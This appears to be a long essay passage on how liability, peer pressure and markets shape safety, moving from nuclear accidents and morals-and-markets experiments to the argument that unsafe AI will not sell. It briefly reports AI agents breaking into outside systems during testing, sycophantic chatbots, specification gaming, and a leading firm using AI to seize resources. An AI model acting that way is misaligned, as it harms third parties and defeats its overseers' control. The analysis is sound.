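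In the model, a firm that can lose only $40 billion from an accident that does $90 billion to $190 billion of harm accepts between two and five times the proper risk. That seems too small a distortion to explain what TEPCO did. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, where the defences were designed for about 6. Managers asked for further study and did not build a higher wall. If a wall would have cost $500 million and the chance of such a wave was one in 1,000 a year, TEPCO could expect to lose about $800 million of its own money over 20 years without the wall. Even a company that ignored everyone else's losses should then have built it. The managers apparently did not believe their engineers' calculation, and liability cannot make a firm guard against a danger it does not take seriously.

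Regulation did not make up for this either. The Japanese regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 a parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

### Operators who policed one another

American operators learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident could hurt all of them. The regulator stopped issuing new licences for a time and imposed costly changes on every plant, and public opposition grew. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is about the institute.

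INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many on loan from other companies, to grade each plant about every two years. It reports the grade privately to the company. At an annual meeting, the chief executives hear how all the plants compare, so a bad grade embarrasses a company's chief executive in front of the others. The regulator also required operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, because it feared that a company might be unable to afford it. They now buy at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site, all from an industry-owned mutual insurer that considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

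The shared second layer of the Price-Anderson scheme gives the companies a further reason to watch one another. If an accident at one reactor required every reactor's full contribution to the fund, the owners of the other 94 would pay about $14.9 billion. An inspection that cut the chance of this by one in 10,000 a year would be worth about $1.5 million a year to them. In 1979, however, the contribution was only $5 million per reactor, so the companies then mainly feared the public and the regulator.

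Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of this pressure. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Private criticism had much more force once the company needed the regulator's permission to restart the plant.

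Emergency shutdowns at American plants became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules in those years, and companies earned more from plants that ran without interruption. INPO worked under unusually favourable conditions. The operators sold electricity mostly in separate territories, so they lost nothing by sharing safety lessons, and they were few enough for all their chief executives to meet in one room.

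### Chernobyl, a failure without a market

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test and burned for days. The Soviet state, not a private company, had designed, built and run the reactor and supervised its safety. The state also prohibited liability insurance, apparently because officials feared that insured parties would take less care, as Shavell noted in his 1986 paper.

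In principle, a state that owns its reactors bears more of the harm from an accident than a company does. Most of the victims are its own citizens, it pays for their treatment and resettlement, and it has far more than $560 million to lose. Under the model, this should have made the Soviet Union careful, but the people who made the decisions did not bear those losses. Managers had production targets to meet, and secrecy kept warnings from reaching the people who needed them. In 1975 an accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad had exposed some of the design's dangers. Inserting the control rods to shut down a reactor of this type could briefly increase its power. Designers knew this by 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl had no clear warning of it when they pressed the shutdown button.

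The reactor also lacked the strong containment building that had held back most of the radiation at Three Mile Island. American plants had such buildings mainly because regulators required them, so the contrast between the two accidents is not evidence that private ownership is safer. The Soviet system had no market, but it also had no independent regulator, and no free press or courts through which the public could force managers or ministers to listen.

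Fallout from Chernobyl spread over much of Europe. Farmers in Sweden and Britain lost meat sales. Their own governments compensated them, and the Soviet Union paid nothing to people abroad.

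## Do buyers and competing sellers mind harm to others? Evidence from 2013 to 2025

American shoppers gave up many CFC sprays while many drivers kept buying leaded petrol, but the two cases differed in too many ways to show why. In a laboratory, economists can keep the product, price and harm the same and change only whether people decide alone or trade with one another. Several teams have done this since 2013, with disputed results.

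### A mouse for ten euros

In "Morals and Markets" (2013), the German economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered 124 people a choice between receiving 10 euros and saving a mouse's life. The participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. The mice were real and healthy, but were left over from animal experiments and would have died if nobody had saved them. The researchers bought and housed the mice that participants saved. About 46% of the participants took the money.

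Other participants traded in pairs, with a "seller" and a "buyer" bargaining over how to split 20 euros. If they agreed, a mouse died. Over ten rounds, 26 of the 36 sellers (72.2%) were willing at some point to accept 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the share was 75.9%, and the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral concerns, and *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) compared their participants to shoppers who object to child labour but look for the cheapest clothes.

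A minority refused to trade at all. *Markets Tempt*, an online commentary, quotes the paper's finding that 27.1% of people deciding alone would not give up their mouse even for 50 euros. In the two-person market, 22.2% of traders never made a deal.

The falling price is weak evidence that anyone's morals changed. Suppose nine sellers face seven buyers, and seven of the sellers would have let a mouse die for 3 euros from the start. As the buyers discover this, the price drops towards 3 euros, although no seller has become more callous. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, went further and argued that the results as a whole support the exact opposite of what Falk and Szech had claimed.

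### Ten chances to take the money

In the earlier experiment, the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from that of repetition. In their experiment, 404 students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the researchers donate 60 francs, enough for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some bargained in pairs over the 20 francs, and others decided alone which splits to accept. Half of each group did this once and half ten times.

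The table gives the share of people willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds, judged by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, judged by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Falk and Szech compared one round of deciding alone with ten rounds of bargaining. Repeating that comparison gives almost the same gap they found, but bargaining makes no significant difference when the number of rounds is equal.

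Part of the effect of repetition arises because both teams counted a person who refused nine times and gave in once as someone who gave in. Among those deciding alone for ten rounds, 57 of 98 changed their price at least once. Judged by their lowest price, 89.5% of these 57 would take 10 francs or less, but judged by their highest, only 42.1% would. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a good deed in one round as permission to take the money in another. Repetition still raises the share who give in by about 16 percentage points when people are classified by their median price, which a single lapse cannot move much. Real customers also choose repeatedly, so a boycott requires them to refuse many times.

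The team also asked 62 other students how most people would judge someone who took the 20 francs. All but one expected most people to call it socially inappropriate. Yet 62% of participants in the experiment who made the choice alone and only once would give up the operation for 20 francs or less. A survey asking whether people disapprove of a harmful product would therefore greatly overestimate how many refuse to buy it.

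### Paying more to spare a stranger

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built an experiment that was closer to a real market than splitting 20 francs with a stranger. Firms chose what to make and set a price, and consumers chose among the offers. A firm could make a cheap product that took 60 units of money from a third person, who had no say in the sale, or spend 10 units more to make a version that harmed nobody. Both versions were worth the same to the consumer.

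In Switzerland, the harmless version took roughly 45% of the market and kept a higher price throughout. It would have sold nothing if everyone had been selfish. Adding competing sellers, or telling consumers less about the products, did not generally eliminate this demand. In China, the harmless version's share was only about 16%, even though Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others when they made choices outside a market. People in the two countries may have had different ideas about what a shopper owes strangers.

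In both countries, consumers showed less concern for the third person than did people who faced a comparable choice outside a market. The Zurich result on bargaining therefore doesn't show that markets in general leave concern for others intact, as its authors acknowledge. The two experiments are compatible if choosing among competing offers reduces people's concern in a way that haggling with one other person does not.

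Bartling, Valero and Weber varied consumers' incomes in a laboratory market, and richer consumers bought a larger share of responsible products. That fits the CFC boycott, which cost shoppers almost nothing.

### "Someone else will sell it"

A seller who minds the harm may still make the sale, reasoning that the customer would otherwise buy from someone else. This "replacement excuse" is sometimes true. When Dow stopped making napalm, the Air Force bought it from American Electric.

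In "Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes" (2020), Falk and Szech, with Thomas Neuber, tested whether people are more willing to cause harm when their own choice may not affect the outcome. They offered money to people in groups of eight, and if even one member took it, eight mice died. More people took the money than when each decided alone about one mouse. A member who expected somebody else to take it could tell himself that his own choice would change nothing.

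It seems to follow that more competition, by supplying more potential replacements, must make sellers behave worse. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, argue that under certain conditions it does not. In their model, each firm chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct a. The firm's owner stops making the product more ethical when

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Here W′(a) is the harm that one more step of ethical conduct prevents per unit sold, and α is the weight the owner gives to that harm relative to profit. The step adds c′(a) to the production cost per unit. φ′(a) is how much less attractive the step makes the product to the buyer, so it is negative if buyers like ethical products. The equation does not include the number of rivals or how sensitive customers are to price.

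Suppose a change to a product spares outsiders 20 dollars of harm per unit, but adds 1 dollar to the cost of each unit and makes the product worth 2 dollars less to buyers. An owner who makes the change and cuts her price by 2 dollars keeps all her customers, so no competitor replaces her, but she earns 3 dollars less per unit. If she values a stranger's dollar at a fifth of her own, preventing the harm is worth 4 dollars to her, and she makes the change. She would do the same whether her profit was 30 dollars a unit under weak competition or 5 dollars under strong competition. If she valued a stranger's dollar at only a tenth of her own, she would not make the change even as a monopolist.

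Stronger competition makes it easier for sellers to lose customers, but it also lowers the profit lost with each one. In the model, these two effects cancel exactly. This result depends on several conditions, each of which can fail in a real market.

The owner has to be able to cut her price. If competition has already reduced her profit to 2 dollars a unit, the change would cost her 3 dollars a unit, so she would lose a dollar on every sale. She would then have to behave more like her less scrupulous rivals or close. Dewatripont and Tirole find that charities and very ethical firms face this problem when they compete with ordinary companies. In *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025), Ponthière and Stevens see this problem as a serious objection to the whole defence of markets, because competition removes the most ethical sellers.

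A regulator or a platform may also fix the price. Doctors who all charge the same fee can compete instead by handing out false sick notes. With more doctors in town, a doctor who refuses loses more patients, while the profit on each patient stays the same, so competition does make conduct worse. Where customers prefer ethical sellers, competition at a fixed price improves conduct, because sellers can only win customers by behaving well.

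The cost of good conduct also has to grow in step with sales. The cost of fitting a valve to every heater does, but a safety research programme costs the same however many units the firm sells. Suppose such a programme costs 6 million dollars, and the firm's owner values the harm it prevents at 1 dollar per unit she sells. If she sells 10 million units, the programme is worth 10 million dollars to her, so she pays for it. If a rival takes half of those sales, it is worth only 5 million, and she drops it.

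Finally, the owner's concern about consequences has to grow in proportion to her sales. If she instead cares only about not doing harm herself, avoiding it costs her more as her firm's sales grow, and less as more rivals enter and reduce those sales.

### When buyers cannot tell firms apart

In the original model, customers who care about ethics can see what each firm does. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, changed only that assumption. Their customers know how the industry behaves on average but not how any one firm behaves, much as buyers in Shavell's heater market know only how often heaters burst in general. The equation becomes

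αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(ā)/n

where ā is the industry's average conduct and n is the number of firms. One firm's improvement now moves the average by only one nth.

Suppose customers would pay $6 more for a product that harms nobody, and it costs $2 more to make. A monopolist that switched to it would gain $4 a unit. Now suppose there are ten firms and customers judge the industry as a whole. If one firm switches, the industry improves by a tenth, so customers pay all ten firms 60 cents more. The firm that switched loses $1.40 a unit, so no firm would switch for profit. Competition therefore erodes good conduct by making it a public good within the industry, though an owner's conscience matters as much as before. If customers prefer the harmful product, competition discourages harm instead, because a firm that behaves badly has to share the reward with its rivals.

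Baland and Ferroni mention eco-labels and fair-trade labels as one remedy. S. C. Johnson's promise on its spray cans worked like such a label, because it let shoppers tell the company's products from its competitors'.

Cars offer some of the best evidence that competition can help when buyers care and can see the difference. In "Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices", Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou and colleagues (2023) studied the patents of more than 8,500 firms in the car industry, in about 40 countries. They compared the number of patents on clean technology, such as electric and hybrid engines, with the number on ordinary combustion engines. They used international surveys to estimate how much people in each firm's markets were willing to sacrifice for the environment.

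Firms whose customers cared more about the environment shifted their patenting towards clean technologies, and the shift was larger where competition was stronger. This is because a firm selling the same car as its rivals has to compete on price, which cuts its profits. A cleaner car lets it avoid this, but only if enough buyers want one. A plausible rise in both competition and environmental concern raised clean innovation as much as a large increase in fuel prices did. Research costs are mostly fixed, so splitting the market among more firms could have discouraged innovation, but here the wish to stand out from rivals was evidently stronger.

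The study covers real companies over many years, which a laboratory experiment cannot do, but it has to infer causes from differences that were not randomly assigned. Countries where people care more about the environment also tend to elect governments that regulate cars more strictly, and the statistical controls may not remove all of the effect of that regulation. The study also measures patents rather than cars on the road. Finally, efficient cars save their owners money on fuel, so some of the demand was selfish.

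### Products that their own users would pay to abolish

Companies often point to high sales as proof that customers approve of a product. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in "When Product Markets Become Collective Traps", with more than a thousand American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was 59 dollars for TikTok and 47 dollars for Instagram. Economists normally treat such sums as the product's value to its users.

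The researchers then asked about a different offer, under which the other participating students at the same university would deactivate their accounts too. The average student was now willing to pay 28 dollars for the TikTok deactivation and 10 dollars for the Instagram one. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out their answers.

A TikTok user who leaves the platform alone is 59 dollars worse off than she is now, but if everyone leaves, she is 28 dollars better off. She therefore keeps using a product she would pay to get rid of, which Bursztyn and colleagues call a collective trap. Most of the 59-dollar loss seems to come from being left out, which happens only because her friends are still on the platform.

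In a trap, each new user makes staying out worse for the others. Chile and Peru were in a similar position with their battleships and submarines. An ordinary external cost, such as leaded exhaust, doesn't have this effect. Other people's leaded petrol harmed a driver's children whichever fuel she bought, but it did not make unleaded any less useful to her. A company that buys a new technology because its competitors have bought it may also be in a trap, and the seller can then infer little from its order about whether the company is glad the technology exists.

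Some of the students did like the platforms, though the averages don't show this. A four-week test among students is also narrow, and people may misjudge what life would be like if everyone left, since few have experienced it. But the gap between needing 59 dollars and paying 28 is too wide to dismiss as a misunderstanding, and usage figures alone could not have revealed it.

### Boycotts and shareholder votes

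People who dislike what a company does can stop buying from it or sell their shares, which economists call exit. Shareholders can instead keep their shares and vote for a change, which is called voice. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two in "Exit versus Voice" (2022).

When customers or investors leave a company because of the harm it does, others can replace them. If some customers stop buying, the price falls a little, and people who don't mind the harm buy more. If ethical investors sell, the share price dips and others buy the shares at a discount. The company changes only if it loses more than the change would cost. If it earns 50 million dollars a year and cleaning up would cost 10 million a year, a boycott has to cut its profit by more than a fifth every year. Each person who joins also gives something up for a very small effect.

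Shareholders who care only slightly about others can still have reason to vote for a clean-up. Suppose it would cost the company 10 million dollars and spare outsiders 30 million dollars of harm. An investor who owns one millionth of the company would lose 10 dollars, while everyone else would gain about 20 million dollars on balance. If her vote decides the matter, she should vote yes as long as she values a stranger's dollar at more than one two-millionth of her own. If the clean-up would cost more than the harm it prevents, she has reason to vote no, because her concern covers the other shareholders as well as the victims.

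Broccardo and colleagues conclude that voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly concerned about others. Exit, such as a boycott, does so only if everyone is strongly concerned. If most investors are entirely selfish, the vote fails and a boycott by the minority does more good than voting, though usually not enough.

The result depends on who holds the votes. A founder with 30% of the same company would lose 3 million dollars from the clean-up, while everyone else would gain 23 million. She would vote yes only if she valued a stranger's dollar at more than 13 cents. Many companies have owners who control most of the votes, or have no public shareholders. The model also assumes that investors know what they are voting on and how much harm it would prevent. Organising is easier for customers in one respect, because anyone can stop buying without permission,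 as the users who left ChatGPT over its military work did in 2026.

### From a mouse to a catastrophe

In all the laboratory studies, the harm was certain and small, and the participants knew exactly what it was. A person who gave up a 60-franc donation for leprosy surgery knew that the money would not be donated. A reactor or a new weapon, by contrast, may never harm anyone, but it could harm millions.

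Taken at face value, the shopping experiment suggests that consumers' concern for others could restrain even large dangers. A consumer who pays 10 units to spare a stranger a loss of 60 values the stranger's money at a sixth of her own or more. Suppose the service described earlier, with 100 million subscribers who each gain 20 dollars a month, or 240 a year, might cause a disaster costing 10 trillion dollars. If the chance is one in 50 a year, each subscription does 2,000 dollars of expected harm a year. A subscriber who values strangers' money at a sixth of her own counts that as 333 dollars, more than her gain, and cancels. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is 10 dollars, which she counts as less than 2, and she stays. Her choice depends on how likely she thinks the disaster is.

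Uncertainty may also weaken a buyer's concern about harm to others. "Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving" (Exley, 2016) found that people marked down a donation for being risky much more when the alternative was money for themselves than when it was a safer donation. They seemed to use the risk as an excuse to keep the money. A subscriber who enjoys a service has the same motive to decide that its danger to others is too speculative to act on.

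Whether harm falls on a few people or many seems to matter less. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a 2019 follow-up in which buyers and sellers behaved almost as responsibly when the harm was spread over many people as when it was concentrated. This is encouraging for technologies that do a little harm to each of many people.

But people tend to respond weakly to the total size of a harm. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was about 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds, 78 dollars to save 20,000 and 88 dollars to save 200,000. If buyers think about technology in this way, a product that endangers a whole country might need only the same small discount to outsell a safe one as a product that endangers one neighbour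 would.

In Bartling, Weber and Yao's market, each harmful sale hurt one person, so a 45% share for the harmless version spared about 45% of the possible victims. But a disaster that one reckless company could cause doesn't shrink in proportion to its sales. Customers who switched to more careful rivals would make the world safer only if the lost income forced the reckless company to stop or change what it was building.

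## The argument that unsafe AI will not sell, 2016 to 2026

A reckless AI company would be less dangerous if its systems were so hard to control that nobody wanted them. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has come closest to arguing that nobody will want such systems. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now chairs the company AMI Labs. In 2016 he wrote on Facebook that a machine could take over the world only if its designers made many stupid mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. He labelled the post as not really serious, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, took the label to cover only a later passage, which proposed building one AI to destroy another.

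### The argument in four steps

LeCun has made his case in pieces over a decade. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. Customers want AI systems that do as they are told.
2. Systems that misbehave lose sales, so an unsafe product costs its maker money.
3. Firms therefore fix faults as they appear, and sell a product widely only once it works.
4. Repeated refinement of this kind makes a technology safe, as it did with cars and airliners.

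The first two steps rest on the same economics as the water heater. The other two are about engineering, and LeCun has said more about those. In 2023 he wrote that every new technology goes through a prototype, a small trial, a limited release and repairs before wider use, and that governments then set safety standards. So he does not rely on customers alone. He also expects mistakes, and *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but "will not wipe out humanity". He compared worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920.

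The third step works only if faults appear while they are still small.

### How much warning there will be

In April 2023 LeCun argued about this on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. LeCun said that in the worst case nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe, so nobody would deploy them. Some readers took him to mean that there was no danger.

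Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought LeCun was too optimistic but defended him against that reading. He argued that someone can expect people to see a threat and stop without denying that the threat exists, and that this expectation is a reason to support measuring the danger and building institutions that can slow development. Christiano thought the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get, and how reliably a company like Meta would stop if it could not make its AI safe. LeCun had called a very sudden jump in ability "utterly impossible". Christiano also thought the most extreme version was very unlikely, but he put the chance of a rise over a few months at more than 10%, depending on how it is defined.

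How fast AI's capabilities grow matters a great deal for repeated refinement. Suppose a company needs six months to trace and repair a serious fault. If AI takes five years to go from tricking a customer to disabling a power grid, the company has time for ten rounds of repair, but if AI takes only three months, the company cannot finish one.

A reader commenting on an earlier argument in *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more* said that many people expect it to be easy to notice when AI needs safeguards and to add them then, while the people who build safeguards expect neither to be easy. The reader admitted that this proves little, because everyone thinks their own job is hard.

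LeCun also believes the danger will not come from today's chatbots. He says they will not lead to human-level AI, although in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him calling for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe through adjustments after the main training. But ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so customers have evidently not insisted on the kind of safety that LeCun considers necessary for more powerful machines.

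### What customers reward

The evidence for the first step is good. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, because users had taught it to post racist abuse. In 2022 OpenAI reported that reviewers preferred the answers of a small version of GPT-3, trained to follow instructions, to those of the original model, which was more than a hundred times larger. A developer that wants to sell AI to offices has a strong reason to make it reliable and obedient.

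Some AI also sells because it makes other products safer. LeCun says that automatic emergency brakes, which use the kind of neural network he helped to invent, have cut frontal collisions by 40%. But Europe has made these brakes compulsory, so carmakers did not fit them only because customers wanted them.

An AI system that follows every instruction does not protect other people from its customer, since it will also obey a thief. It may not protect the customer either, because an instruction can leave out something important. Muehlhauser's reply to LeCun quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared this problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. If a company tells a system to cut delivery times and does not mention road accidents, the system may speed up deliveries in a way that causes more accidents, and the company may be pleased with the result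 until it learns about them.

Customers could also prefer a product that is bad for them. Chatbots tend to flatter people and support what they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. If users liked this, competition would produce more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether users like sycophancy in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026).

In March 2026 the two economists recruited 1,510 American adults online and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They made about a third of the decisions without help. For the rest, they talked for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning. Afterwards they rated the conversation and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again.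 The researchers carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants, so that everyone had some reason to answer honestly.

The extra instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77%. But users rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. The ordinary chatbot, despite its flattery, tended to draw people away from their first leaning, which 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had not expected. The more flattering version had no clear effect on choices.

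The experiment gives LeCun's argument limited support. The ordinary chatbot was already flattering, so the results show only that users did not want more flattery, not that they would prefer a frank adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much flattery as users like. They also warn that the results could differ for politics or personal quarrels, where people have more at stake personally.

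The commercial penalty for extra flattery was also small. Users in the experiment were 5.6 points more likely to want the newer model, GPT-5.2, than the older GPT-4o. If the effects of flattery and the newer model add up, a developer could make GPT-5.2 more flattering and still beat the less flattering GPT-4o by about 4 points. Users also could not easily tell the difference in quality. On questions with a correct answer, the more flattering chatbot seems to have improved users' accuracy less than the ordinary one did, yet it left them more confident in their decisions.

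### Why jets became safe

LeCun's favourite comparison is with jet airliners. In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people into an untested jet, flown it across the Atlantic and hoped for the best, and that airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". The magazine's editors noted that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

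The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, fits his account well. It began carrying passengers in 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people, and the airline grounded the fleet. Investigators put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights, until the metal cracked at the corner of an opening. Rival manufacturers learned from the findings. De Havilland redesigned the plane, but by the time it returned to service in 1958, Boeing's 707 was about to take most of its market. Jets kept getting safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that the chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

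Aviation had three advantages, however. Crashes are visible, and investigators can usually determine the cause from the wreckage. Passengers bear most of the harm, and they are also the customers. Certification is compulsory, so no airline could offer cheaper fares by flying an uncertified jet. The United States has required certification since 1926, when Congress passed a law that the aviation industry had asked for because its leaders thought flying would never become a large business without federal safety standards. Customers and regulators together produced the safety record, so we cannot infer from it what customers would have achieved alone.

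All three advantages together did not prevent the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had given the plane software that could push its nose down without the pilot's command. Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining their pilots, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the new model required simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present the software as a minor change. The regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Other 737 MAX planes kept flying until a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

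AI has these advantages to a lesser degree. A chatbot that gives a million people slightly bad advice causes no visible accident, many of the people AI could harm are not its customers, and American developers don't need a licence to release a general-purpose model. AI can also do harm before it goes on sale. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems while their developers were testing them, before any customer could have refused to buy them.

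### Technologies that did not last

LeCun also argues that people have always feared new technology and have usually been wrong. In a public debate in 2023, he recalled that the Ottoman Empire had banned the printing press and that people had once believed train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he later answered safety worries at a Paris trade fair with an example from the 15th century.

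Such lists mislead because they include only technologies that stayed in use. Suppose people feared 100 new technologies, and 30 proved as dangerous as feared and went out of use. Anyone who looks only at the other 70 will conclude that the fears were always wrong, when they were right in 30 cases. Passenger airships are missing from LeCun's list because the people who thought them dangerous were right. The list also could not include a technology that had killed everyone, because no one would be alive to write it.

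This objection refutes the claim that fears about technology are usually groundless, but it is much weaker against the claim that engineers and customers find faults in time. Passengers gave up airships after the *Hindenburg* fire killed 36 people in 1937, which is how trial and error is supposed to work. Leaded petrol is a much better counterexample, because drivers kept buying it for half a century while the harm remained hidden.

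### Why a developer might sell it anyway

The second step of the argument assumes that an unsafe product loses money. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that people could profit from a system even if they knew it endangered everyone. Its first example is a customer who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. She believes that such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, and she doesn't want that to happen. But her one case adds almost nothing to the danger, so she hires the AI lawyer and saves $9,900.

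The second example is a person who must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will become a threat to humanity. Suppose he values humanity's future ten times as much as his own career. He then considers the risk as bad as losing a tenth of his career. Cancelling the project would hurt his career more than that, so he goes ahead. If the threat would kill all eight billion people, he has accepted 80 million expected deaths.

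The head of an AI company might release an unsafe system even if it could kill him and his family, because people often accept risks to their own lives for money. American regulators, who base their figures largely on the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, a 1% risk of death is worth $130,000, and the head of an AI company could easily gain more than that from a successful release. A rich man would demand more money to take the risk, but that amount would still not account for the harm to almost everyone else. AI Impacts adds that the harm may come decades after the decision, and that a person who expects others to deploy such systems anyway has even less reason to hold back.

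This argument is strongest when the danger is uncertain, distant or shared among many developers. It is much weaker when one release would clearly and quickly kill its own maker, because LeCun is probably right that almost nobody would then go ahead.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) start from a position closer to LeCun's. They accept that AI companies, like firms in most industries, have good reasons to make safe products, and they point out that the people in these companies care about more than profit. But they think the incentives are weaker in AI, partly because developers as well as customers may not understand the systems. A developer that is too confident in a product will not look for the fault that it is supposed to fix in the third step of the argument.

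The same paper discusses why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not abandon safety. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure together make them bear more of the cost of their failures than AI companies do. If so, a newcomer to an established industry inherits rules made in response to earlier accidents. Being first may also matter less than developers think, because a company that enters later can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. The next section uses models of racing companies to examine what happens when being first is profitable.

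Their most serious objection is that a company that suddenly got years ahead of its competitors might use its system to undermine them or seize resources. It would then depend much less on sales, so an unsafe system could be worth building even if it did not sell.

### Learning by use

The best general defence of repeated refinement, *Searching for Safety* (1988) by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, predates modern AI. Wildavsky opposed the rule that nobody should try a technology until someone has shown that it is harmless. He argued that people discover many dangers only by using a technology, so the rule would prevent them from getting the knowledge it requires. The rule also takes no account of the harm that a new technology would prevent. If a vaccine would kill 10 people and save 1,000, banning it because of the 10 would lead to a net 990 more deaths. Wildavsky preferred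 many small trials, in a society rich and flexible enough to recover from those that went wrong. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected, in the case of nuclear power, that trial and error is sensible only if mistakes are small, quickly recognised and possible to correct.

OpenAI adopted a similar approach, which it called iterative deployment. It would release a series of gradually stronger models, rather than keep them private until it had a very powerful one, so that users could find faults and governments could adjust. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans" (quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*). He did not specify there how much danger would trigger the change, and a company that earns money from each release has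 a reason to decide that the moment has not come.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, was more cautious that April. Willison (2023) quotes him asking whether it was wise to build language models into the whole economy before anyone understood how they worked, and warning of "correlated failures". Suppose 1,000 firms each use different software, and each program has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. About 10 firms have a failure each day, and the other 990 can help them and learn from them. If all 1,000 firms use the same model, with the same 1% chance of failing, they all fail together about one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but the firms are now running one large trial instead of the many small ones that Wildavsky wanted.

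Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman worked out what irreversible damage does to the case for learning by use, in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024). In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new, more productive technology that may or may not lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, sectors that have already switched may be unable to switch back. Each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In simplified form, a sector should switch when

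b ≥ p · η · D / (r − g)

The sector's yearly gain from switching is b, p is people's current estimate of the chance of a disaster in the coming year, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. D is the yearly damage if it could not, r is the interest rate used to discount the future, and g is the rate at which the technology's productivity grows. Gains and damage both grow at rate g, so the present value of all the future damage is D/(r − g). Wildavsky's advice works best when every mistake is reversible. In that case η is zero, and the sector should switch at once and go back if anything goes wrong.

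Suppose switching gains a sector $10 billion a year, a disaster would cause $30 billion of damage a year, and η is 0.5, r is 5% and g is 2%. The present value of the damage is then $1 trillion, and the sector should switch only once p is 2% or less. Suppose also that the technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. p starts at 5%, so the sector should wait. After 14 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to 20% and p has fallen to 2%, so the sector can switch. The table changes one of these figures at a time.

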